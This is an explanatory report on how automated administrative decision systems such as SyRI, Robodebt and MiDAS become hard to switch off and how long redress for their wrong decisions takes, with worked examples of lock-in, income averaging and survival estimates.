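# How quickly automated administrative decision procedures become hard to reverse

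## What is an automated administrative decision, and what does it mean to reverse one?

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body about a particular person or firm, such as whether a family gets housing benefit, how much tax a shopkeeper owes, or whether a traveller may enter the country. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines it by whether it could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Governments have used computers for this work since the 1960s, and in some services software now makes most decisions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns received each year.

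An automated decision procedure is a routine in which software makes an official decision about a person, or produces the score or draft that largely settles it. The definition includes scores and drafts because an official often still signs the decision. The Government of Canada's rules similarly apply when a system gives an officer a recommendation, score or summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. They do not apply to software that merely checks a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion suits rules meant to protect human judgment, but a study of reversal has to include such software because it can be as hard to replace as any other.

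### Fixed rules, scores and language models

The oldest procedures consist of fixed rules in code. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how one of them issues Dutch speeding fines. A roadside camera photographs the number plate. Police clerks enter the data and send them over a network to a central collection agency, where computers issue the fine. A driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed amount whatever the circumstances. Before 1990, speeding came under criminal law, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a traffic sign had clearly been missing, but the new law did not permit this.

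A statistical score uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as a claim containing an error. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions scores some benefit claims this way. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests and found that the department had developed at least five scoring models, four of which were still in pilot at the time of the requests. A flagged claim goes to at least one human caseworker, and the claimant is asked further questions. The score does not itself lead to an automatic refusal, but it largely determines which claims staff investigate.

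Language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read and write documents. A benefit office typically uses them to summarize cases. A claimant sends in a tenancy agreement, some payslips and a long letter, the model condenses them to a page, and the officer decides the case from that page. If the model leaves out the sentence about the claimant's illness, the officer may never learn of it. The Government of Canada lists such summaries among the uses its rules cover.

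How a procedure can be changed depends on where its rule is. With fixed rules, a programmer can in principle find the line that sets the amount of a fine and edit it. But in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found that even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, because programmers had been adding to the old applications for years. A score depends on weights that analysts estimated from data, and changing it usually means estimating them again. A language model's output depends on a written instruction and on the model itself, which an outside company often supplies and updates.

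### From the counter to the design office

Software also changed who does the judging. Bovens and Zouridis followed this change in the Dutch student grants office. In the office's early days, officials knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They had wide discretion to judge each case as they saw fit. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Women might get less than men, on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats.

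Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step requires standardising the steps before it. To print decisions, an office needs set categories of decision and a fixed list of facts to collect for them. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials who had awarded grants. A person looked at a case only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency began linking its computers to the records of the tax authorities and the municipalities. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, an organisation whose staff build, link and maintain systems and handle hardly any individual cases.

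Automation moved discretion to the designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decide what a vague term in a statute will mean in code. In the student grants system, an administrative court did not accept their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. When an official misreads a rule, the mistake affects only the cases she handles, but a designer's mistake affects every case until somebody changes the program. Zouridis and colleagues later added data analysts to this group, because analysts look for patterns in the records and so influence which cases count as risky.

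This account covers large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and its proponents do not extend it to schools or courts. Zouridis and colleagues also cite 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that staff at the bottom of such agencies still had room to interpret, though less visibly than before.

The way the change came about matters most for reversing it. Ministers and managers approved new regulations and IT budgets one at a time, and according to Bovens and Zouridis, there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable. A later government therefore has no single decision to reverse.

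### Four things that reversal can mean

People who want a government to reverse an automated system may be asking it to switch the system off, restore a working alternative, change the rule the system applies, or correct the system's past decisions. An invented example shows how much these can differ.

Suppose a city launches a program in January 2020 that decides claims for housing benefit. The program counts every adult in a household as helping with the rent and lowers the benefit accordingly, even if the adult is a disabled son with no income. By spring 2022 it has wrongly cut the payments of 3,000 households, and an ombudsman publishes a critical report.

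| Reversal | What the invented city does | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system off | The IT department stops the program | April 2022 |
| Restoring a working alternative | The city hires and trains clerks to decide claims by hand | November 2022 |
| Changing the rule | The council exempts adults without income, and programmers rewrite and relaunch the program | September 2023 |
| Correcting past decisions | Staff trace the 3,000 households, recalculate and pay | March 2027 |

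Newspapers would probably report in April 2022 that the city had scrapped the system. But new claimants would then have nobody to decide their claims, and the 3,000 households would not have received any money. A fallback, meaning another way of making the same decisions that staff can start using immediately, would have closed the gap between April and November. The order can also differ. The city could have corrected the rule within weeks without switching anything off, or it could have started repaying people while the program kept making the same mistake.

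Redress mainly means correcting past decisions. The agency has to find the people it wrongly decided against, correct their cases and compensate them. This is hard partly for technical reasons. Zouridis and colleagues found that it is difficult in most IT systems to give a decision retroactive effect. Where a system had stored a decision as a code and the agency later withdrew the decision, staff could not delete the entry, only attach a note that it was inaccurate. Some losses also remain after a case is corrected, as when a family that lost its flat in 2021 receives a payment in 2027 but does not get the flat back.

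### Switching costs, lock-in and the reversal window

Now suppose that no ombudsman had stepped in and the same program had run until 2030. In the program's first month, a programmer could have corrected the assumption about adults in two weeks. Ten years later, the school meals office uses the program's output to decide who gets free meals, the clerks who once assessed claims by hand have retired, and a bylaw repeats the program's categories word for word. The error is the same, but the switching cost, meaning the money, time and disruption needed to move from one procedure to another, has grown.

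Path dependence is the process by which each step along a course makes leaving it more expensive. Bovens and Zouridis describe a loop of this kind, in which introducing software increases the pressure on an agency to centralise the organisation, formalise the law and standardise the work, and these changes encourage more software. Path dependence can end in lock-in, where switching costs keep a procedure in place even though a better one is available.

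The reversal window is the time after launch during which a reversal still costs less than the responsible body would gain from it or is willing to pay for it. If the city would pay at most €500,000 to correct its rule, and the correction costs €10,000 in 2020 and €2 million in 2030, the window for changing the rule closes sometime between those years, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Each of the other three reversals has its own window. A closed window can reopen if a court ruling or a scandal raises the amount a government is willing to pay.

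The definition is somewhat questionable because it counts the gain to the responsible body, which may not bear the losses of the people it decides about. A city that ignores the losses its mistake causes 3,000 households will consider correction too expensive long before those households would.

Lock-in is hard to establish in a real case. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a score that estimates a person's risk of long-term unemployment and guides the help they get, changed little in its fundamentals for nearly two decades after critics first raised its risks. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI*, accepts another scholar's explanation that path dependence and low cost were two main reasons, and adds that there was little interest in redesigning the tool with welfare clients. Only path dependence points to lock-in, because an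 agency that keeps a tool for its low cost may simply prefer it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to change a technology early, even if waiting makes change harder. At first, nobody knows enough about the technology's harmful effects to say what should change. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everybody could see the pollution, too much else depended on the car.

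Technologies become hard to change partly because they depend on one another. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to another cause, the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. For a benefits system, these would be suppliers, neighbouring agencies and the staff who run it.

British housing benefit is a small example of how hard it can be to predict an automated procedure's effects early on. When the Department for Work and Pensions extended risk profiling to all claimants, it relied on a pilot, the usual way to learn about effects in advance. In the pilot, two out of three high-risk cases involved a wrong payment. After three years of real use, the figure was one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The campaign group put the cost of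 the needless checks at about £4.4 million.

Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve the problem. Since mistakes are bound to happen, he advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where errors can be found quickly and cheaply and do little damage in the meantime. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he identified in inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Many national benefit systems would show several of these signs. Genus and Stirling also draw from his work a set of qualities to look for in any innovation, among them inclusion, openness, flexibility and reversibility.

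In *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, Láncos (2026) applies three of these (inclusion, openness and reversibility) to public authorities that decide by algorithm. She uses "reversibility" chiefly to mean that a person can learn the reasons for a flawed decision, ask for a human being and contest the result. In Hungary, for example, the authority must state in a speeding fine notice that the decision was automated and that the driver may ask it for a full review. This corrects past decisions one at a time, on request. An agency could do this well and still be unable to replace the system that produces the errors. Láncos calls for more research on path dependency and dependence on vendors.

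### When staying put is the right choice

Croy objects that Collingridge never showed that the ability to change course is worth the money it costs, since mistakes may be rare or trivial. A city cannot spend its whole budget on detecting and correcting errors. To decide how much to spend, it needs some forecast of how bad they will be, which Collingridge said it could not have. Croy answers that ignorance is seldom complete. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. A city that buys a benefits program today is in a position more like that of 1990, because it can study other governments' failures.

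Stability also has value because claimants can plan around a rule that stays the same, and advisers and courts learn how it works. Zouridis and colleagues credit automation in large agencies with faster processing, less paperwork and more equitable treatment, because officials' prejudices no longer affect who gets a benefit. The old student grants office, for example, used its flexibility to give some women less money.

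A procedure that has run for thirty years may be locked in or may just be good, and its age and high switching costs are not enough to tell which. To show that it is locked in, someone has to name an alternative and show that it would treat people better, even after accounting for the errors and delays that switching would cause.

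## How long have governments taken to stop automated systems that drew serious criticism?

Governments that switched off a criticised benefit or tax system have mostly done so two to six years after launch. This range comes from a small number of well-known cases and leaves out systems that are still running. It also doesn't show how long a system stays easy to reverse, because it records when governments stopped a system but not how hard that was.

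### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. During 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 cases. In 31 of them, the system was already in use. Nine systems ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

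Most cancellations had several causes, so the counts add up to more than 61.

| Reason for cancelling | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials or politicians doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
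| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had drawn critical media coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Of the 19 cases counted as legal action, nine were city council bans and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and one became unnecessary because the system ended before the court could review it.

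The overall count is a poor guide to how easily a benefits office can stop using an automated system. Of the 61 systems, 32 are in policing and the courts, only 12 in welfare and benefits, and three in immigration. A police force that gives up facial recognition can go on investigating as it did before, but a benefits office that stops using its program still has to decide claims.

Some of the welfare cancellations received little publicity. Several British councils had bought software that gave each housing benefit claim a risk rating, so that staff could check low-risk claims less thoroughly. North Tyneside dropped it in 2019 because it often rated low-risk claims as high-risk without giving a reason, which delayed people's payments. Another council found that it saved neither time nor postage. Redden and colleagues learned of two of these cancellations only through anonymous interviews,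 so other cancellations probably went unrecorded.

### How a campaign against a system unfolds

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 government and business algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, with a timeline for each built from news articles, court documents and other public sources. When the paper was written, the owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and 16 were still in use.

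They describe six phases:

1. Discovery: people learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they found.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, or refuses to.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm.
6. Death: the owner winds it down, and the people it harmed seek redress.

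The phases can repeat, occur in a different order or be skipped. In May 2019 Jordan launched Takaful, a program partly funded by the World Bank that uses an algorithm to choose which poor households receive cash. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in October 2021. A year later, officials told the organisation that they had changed the algorithm after complaints, so that it no longer predicted how much a household should get, only whether the household was eligible. Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2023, so the dialogue came before the dissemination. Takaful was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

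Johnson and colleagues also compared algorithms that fell within days with those that lasted for years, and found seven factors that made a difference:

- Consumers notice a faulty chatbot and can stop using it, but people whom an agency scores may not know that the score exists.
- The owner's stated purpose, such as lower spending on home care, gives critics something to argue against.
- An algorithm is harder to abandon if other processes depend on it. When US courts struck down algorithms that allocated care, officials scrambled to find another method, such as training human assessors.
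- Public notice before launch gives critics time. Missouri published its planned home-care algorithm for comment, and outside researchers found that it would severely cut care for a large group of residents.
- Independent testers need access to the algorithm or to realistic data. Jordan refused to release the indicators of poverty that Takaful used.
- Visible criticism speeds up a decision. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a child-protection score for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and it decided to stop two weeks later.
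- Law matters too. Passing an explicit ban took far less time than persuading a court to apply an older law.

The last point fits another of their findings, that algorithms ended by court or executive enforcement took much longer to stop, often several years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. One of them asked the state to go back to human assessors, but the state abandoned the algorithm only after three years and a court ruling. In Idaho, the lawyers for people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

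Courts may not be the whole cause of the delay. Johnson and colleagues give no average durations, and the systems that courts ended differ in other ways from those that owners abandoned by choice. A case reaches a judgment only if the owner has refused to stop. The owners who stopped by choice include technology companies such as Meta, which took down the public demonstration of its Galactica language model within three days, and nobody relied on Galactica to pay their rent. Courts ended three of the five benefit systems among the 40, so the finding that most owners abandoned their algorithms by choice may not hold for benefits.

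### SyRI and the Polish profiling system

The Dutch and Polish governments each ran an automated welfare system that a court found unlawful. The Dutch system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several agencies, such as a city and the tax administration, would jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs to apply it. The ministry then combined their data on such things as work, tax, property and housing. If the analysis indicated a raised risk of fraud, the ministry reported the person to the agencies as worth investigating.

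SyRI's start is hard to date. According to The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), officials were already linking records in 2005, when they used water consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. In response to criticism from the data protection authority, investigators moved the matching into a separate environment called the "black box", which they used until 2010. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 anti-fraud projects used SyRI or a precursor, nearly all of them aimed at particular neighbourhoods. SyRI got its own legal basis only on 1 January 2014.

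After that, the agencies used it little. The court lists five projects since 2015. Computable's *Anti-fraudesysteem Syri schendt privacy* (2020) names four cities where the projects took place and reports that practical or technical problems hindered them.

A coalition of civil rights groups, joined later by a trade union federation, sued the state on 27 March 2018. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and declared it not binding. The court found that the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but the court's summary of its ruling contains no such finding.

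SyRI lasted twelve years counting from the first projects, six years from the law, or 22 months from the lawsuit, so whether the courts look fast or slow depends on the starting point. SyRI was also fairly easy to do without, because it picked people to investigate, and benefit offices could presumably go on deciding claims without it.

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software that placed every unemployed person in one of three categories, which determined the help they could get. According to Redden and colleagues, civil society groups, the data protection authority and the Human Rights Commissioner criticised the system as opaque and arbitrary. The Supreme Audit Office found that 80% of staff were unhappy with it. The commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the system lacked a proper legal basis. The court ruled in 2018 that it breached the constitution,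 and the government decided to end it in 2019, five years after its launch.

### Do systems change course only under outside force?

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that routine politics pushes welfare algorithms away from supporting people and towards controlling them, because an agency can easily count the money it saves but not the crises it prevents. In Dedyaev's view, reversing this shift usually takes a court order, a new law or a public scandal. Dedyaev calls the pattern a ratchet, after the device that turns in only one direction.

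Dedyaev used 52 documents to score six state and county systems on six features at 14 points in time. The features include how well appeals work and who bears the burden when the system is wrong. Three systems moved towards control. They were MiDAS, which automatically accused people claiming unemployment benefit in Michigan of fraud; New York's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud; and the Illinois program that assigns Medicaid patients to health plans. The three that did not were a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; a Washington State program for young people leaving foster care; and Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention unit.

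Three out of six cases is weak support for a claim about what is routine, especially since Dedyaev chose the cases to show different parts of the ratchet. Dedyaev also scored every case alone, so another reader of the same documents might have scored them differently.

MiDAS stopped making automated fraud findings in 2015, two years after launch, according to Dedyaev's chronology. Dedyaev nevertheless says that it took nine years of litigation and a $20 million settlement to turn off a system that a single administrative decision had turned on. Those nine years run from 2015 to the settlement in 2024, so they measure how long it took to compensate people for past decisions, not how long it took to switch the system off. The claim that reversal is slow and expensive depends on MiDAS, the only one of the six systems for which Dedyaev could trace the whole cost of a reversal. Even there, Dedyaev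 says, outside force did not return the system to its original state.

Dedyaev also wrongly writes that Michigan's MiDAS and New York's system both emerged from the pandemic, in a comparison meant to test whether a crisis could explain the move towards control. New York's system did, but Michigan launched MiDAS in 2013, so the comparison cannot show that the same crisis led to different results.

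Other cases count against the stronger version of the claim. Dedyaev says that a reversal through ordinary management, at a cost similar to the original change, would disprove it. A case at the Illinois child-protection agency nearly meets that test. According to Redden and colleagues, the agency started using a predictive tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, in 2015 and dropped it in December 2017 because it was unreliable and overloaded caseworkers with new cases. No court ordered the agency to stop, but the contract had also drawn criticism, and the cost of stopping is unclear. Sweden also switched off a system that could withhold unemployment payments, after a 2018 review found that 10–15% of its decisions were wrong.

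Criticism often fails to change a system when the critics cannot compel anyone to act. New York's labour department said its system had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to hand over the data they needed, and the auditors could not force it to. A bill on the matter passed one chamber of the legislature but never got a vote in the other, and the system stayed in use.

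### Ten systems and their dates

The table lists eight systems that governments stopped and two that they did not. "Not dated" means the source gives no date for the first public criticism, even where it describes a lot of criticism.

| System | Launch | First dated public warning | Switch-off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, processing of welfare applications | 2006 (contract) | Not dated | October 2009 | Redden and colleagues |
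| Michigan, matching of food-aid recipients with arrest warrants | December 2012 | Not dated | January 2015 | Redden and colleagues |
| Michigan, automated fraud findings by MiDAS | 2013 | Not dated | September 2015 | Redden and colleagues |
| Denmark, tax collection system EFI | 2013 | 2015 at the latest (official review) | 2015 | Redden and colleagues |
| Netherlands, SyRI | 2014 (law), 2008 (first projects) | 2010 at the latest (of a precursor), March 2018 (lawsuit) | February 2020 | The Hague District Court |
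| Poland, profiling of the unemployed | 2014 | 2018 at the latest (court ruling) | 2019 | Redden and colleagues |
| Bristol, risk rating of benefit claims | October 2014 | Not dated | September 2020 | Redden and colleagues |
| Australia, Robodebt's automated debt notices | 2016 | Not dated | 2019 | Redden and colleagues |
| Jordan, Takaful | May 2019 | June 2023 (Human Rights Watch report) | Still running in 2024 | Johnson and colleagues |
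| New York, unemployment fraud detection | 2020 | Not dated | Still running in 2026 | Dedyaev |

The eight stopped systems ran for 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 6 years, counted in whole years and with SyRI starting in 2014. The median is three years. If SyRI started in 2008, the longest period is twelve years, but the median is still three.

These dates are somewhat uncertain, and a second source confirms the years only for SyRI and MiDAS. The 2006 date for Indiana is the year the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM. The state cancelled the contract less than three years later, so the software can hardly have processed any applications in 2006. The dates for Michigan's food-aid matching cover the period when the state wrongly matched more than 19,000 people, and the program may have run slightly longer. The cases also include no immigration systems, which is a significant gap.

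These cases also give little evidence that courts are slow. Bristol used its risk ratings for almost six years before letting its contract expire, while Michigan's food-aid matching lasted about two years and ended after a class action.

The column that matters most for judging how governments respond to criticism is also the emptiest. The time from launch to switch-off includes the time until somebody raises the alarm and the time until the government acts on it. Pittsburgh's crime prediction program has dates for both, though it is not a benefit system. The city launched it in February 2017, and the public learned of it 20 months later, in October 2018. Johnson and colleagues put its end in June 2020, when the city announced it, but Redden and colleagues report that the mayor had already paused the program in December 2019. The city therefore took either 14 or 20 months to respond. Even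 this much is unknown for most of the benefit systems.

### Counting the systems that are still running

A table like this tends to make governments look quicker than they are. Redden and colleagues searched only for systems that had been paused or cancelled, so a system that critics attacked in 2012 and that still runs today could not appear on their list. Johnson and colleagues did include such systems, but a system that is still running has no end date to include in an average. The table also omits cancellations that happened quietly, which may have been faster or slower than the famous ones.

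The Kaplan-Meier estimator is a standard statistical method for estimating durations when some have not ended yet. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here is how it works for five invented benefit systems.

| System | Years since the first public warning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Switched off |
| B | 3 | Still running |
| C | 4 | Switched off |
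| D | 6 | Switched off |
| E | 8 | Still running |

B and E will last longer than they have so far, so it is wrong to leave them out of the median or to treat them as if they ended today. Both methods give a median of four years. The first uses only the durations of 2, 4 and 6 years.

The estimator goes through the switch-offs in order and calculates, for each one, the share of systems still running just before it that kept running afterward. It then multiplies these shares together.

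| Year | Systems known to have lasted until then | Switched off | Share that kept running | Estimated share of all systems still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

System B counts in year 2 because it was running then, but it drops out of the calculation before year 4 because nobody knows yet whether it will last that long. The median is six years, the first time at which the estimated share of systems still running falls to half or less. Accounting for the two systems that are still running raises the median from four years to six.

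The method assumes that B has the same prospects as the other systems that had lasted three years, which may be false. If B is still running because a dozen other agencies depend on it, it will probably outlast them, and the six-year estimate is too low.

For the ten real systems, measured from launch, the estimator makes very little difference, because only two of them are still running and it can only account for systems in the table. The estimated share still running falls to 70% after two years and to exactly half after three, so the median is still three years. If researchers had missed ten other criticised systems, all still running after more than six years, adding them would raise the estimated share still running after six years to 59%. The share would never fall to half, so there would be no median.

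## Why does switching a system off not undo its decisions?

Switching off an automated procedure prevents new mistaken decisions but leaves the old ones in force. People still owe the debts that the software calculated, and the agency still holds the money it collected, until somebody cancels those decisions and refunds the money. Johnson and colleagues count an algorithm as abandoned once its owner decides to stop developing, deploying or using it because of the harm it may do, so an owner can meet their definition without correcting any past decisions.

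Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each stopped a procedure that had wronged tens or hundreds of thousands of people. In all three places, compensating them took, or will take, at least eight more years.

### How Robodebt turned irregular work into debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers report pay to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt, a federal scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, divided that total evenly among the fortnights. The software then compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the scheme's second compensation settlement. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not send enough information received a debt.

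Suppose Leah, a shop worker, earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights, she correctly reports that she has no pay and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Leah's pay for the year is 13 × $1,600 = $20,800, an average of $800 a fortnight.

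| Each fortnight without work | Using Leah's real pay | Using her averaged pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $800 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($800 − $100) × 0.5 = $350 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $350 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment grows to $4,550, although Leah owes nothing. The averaged figure would have been correct if she had earned $800 every fortnight. Averaging would also have done no harm if her employer had given the exact dates of her job. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the software often averaged over whatever period the employer had indicated, so a vague entry could create a debt for the worker.

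Many people on benefits have irregular incomes. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford notes on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that income averaging is especially likely to fail for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017, when, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he found it hard to believe that the government was using it.

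### Four years of debts and nine years of redress

In late 2014, before Robodebt launched, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly earnings, and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Collingridge's dilemma explains little here, because the department's lawyers had already pointed out the main defect.

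*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview of its public inquiry, reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Tribunals had also repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The government nevertheless continued the scheme for almost three more years, until November 2019.

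Robodebt's starting date is less clear. The commission dates the pilot to April 2015, the court dates the scheme to about July 2015, and Redden and colleagues date the automated notices to 2016. Counted from 2015, Robodebt ran for four years instead of three, and the median running time of the eight stopped systems rises from three to three and a half years.

By the time it ended, the government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by withholding later benefits and tax refunds.

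The refunds went fairly quickly. On 29 May 2020 the responsible minister announced that 373,000 people would be repaid from July (The New Daily, 2020). By the time the two sides settled a class action later that year, the government had already returned $707.9 million (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). It could do this because the same mistake affected every case. Once the government accepted that averaging alone could not prove a debt, staff only had to identify the debts that relied on averaging, without finding out what anyone had really earned. Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to refund $721 million in robo debts* reports that they found about 470,000 such debts.

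Compensation for the harm took much longer. The first settlement, of $112 million, mostly covered interest on the money the government had held. The court approved it in June 2021, and people received their shares in 2022. More than half got less than $300, and one in four got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

In 2021 the judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim that some officials had known it was unlawful or had not cared. In September 2024 two claimants asked for permission to challenge the first settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million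 was for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the compensation would make it the largest class action settlement in Australian history. On 23 June 2026 the court set the first settlement aside and approved the second.

The second settlement lets claimants choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who lost money to a false debt can take $1,750 without proving anything further, and those who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them otherwise. An individual assessment can award up to $20,000 for distress caused by a financial loss and up to $50,000 for a personal injury such as a psychiatric illness. Injury claimants must supply material from a doctor, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed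 Settlement* (2025).

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. At the first deadline in March 2026, the registration rate was only about 34%. Beach thought that many of those entitled probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy, and did not read the rate as approval or disapproval of the settlement. The first settlement had not required them to register.

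In June 2026 the court expected all individual payments to be complete by the end of July 2028. By October that looked too optimistic, because Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave mid-2028 as the start date for these payments.

Refunds of about $751 million and the two settlements add up to roughly $1.4 billion. This is a better measure of what redress cost than The New Daily's figure of more than $2.4 billion. The higher figure is close to the sum of the settlements and the full $1.763 billion in cancelled debts, but people had never paid about $1 billion of those debts. Money magazine also counts $971 million in costs across government agencies, some of which presumably went on running the scheme rather than undoing it.

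### MiDAS stopped after two years and paid compensation after ten

Michigan's MiDAS software automatically made findings of unemployment benefit fraud from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015, according to the dates in the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). The system had cost $52 million. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that it automatically added large fines and that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked its conclusions.

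The unemployment agency counted about 40,000 false accusations that resulted from computer errors. Some of the accused had to pay, or lost their tax refunds, before they had a chance to present evidence, according to the court order quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

Claimants sued in 2015. In the summer of 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's arguments and ruled that the claimants could receive monetary compensation (Michigan Public, 2022). That autumn, the legislature set aside $20 million and the state agreed to settle. The settlement received final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings ended.

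The "nine years" that Dedyaev gives for MiDAS were taken up by redress, not by switching the system off, since the automated findings had stopped after 23 months. Most of the delay came from the dispute over whether the state owed compensation. After the Supreme Court settled that question, agreeing on an amount, deciding who qualified and preparing the payments took less than two years.

The settlement was generous to the people it covered but left out most of those accused. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people were to get back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them. They were about one in thirteen of those accused. People who had never lost money did not qualify, nor did those from whom the state had first taken money before a cut-off date. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To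 UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for everyone they could represent within the limits the Supreme Court had set.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an allowance towards childcare costs, and it combined a risk model with a harsh rule. From 2013 the model scored parents by how likely their claims were to contain errors, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether a parent had Dutch nationality.

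Under the rule, the tax administration reclaimed the entire allowance for the year if staff found that parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and owed €1,500 herself, but had receipts for only €1,400, would have had to repay the full €12,000.

Switching off the model would have changed which parents staff investigated, but those parents would still have faced ruinous debts under the same rule. Changing the rule mattered more, and that happened in October 2019, when the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, abandoned the reading of the law on which the rule was based. In December 2020 the government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000.

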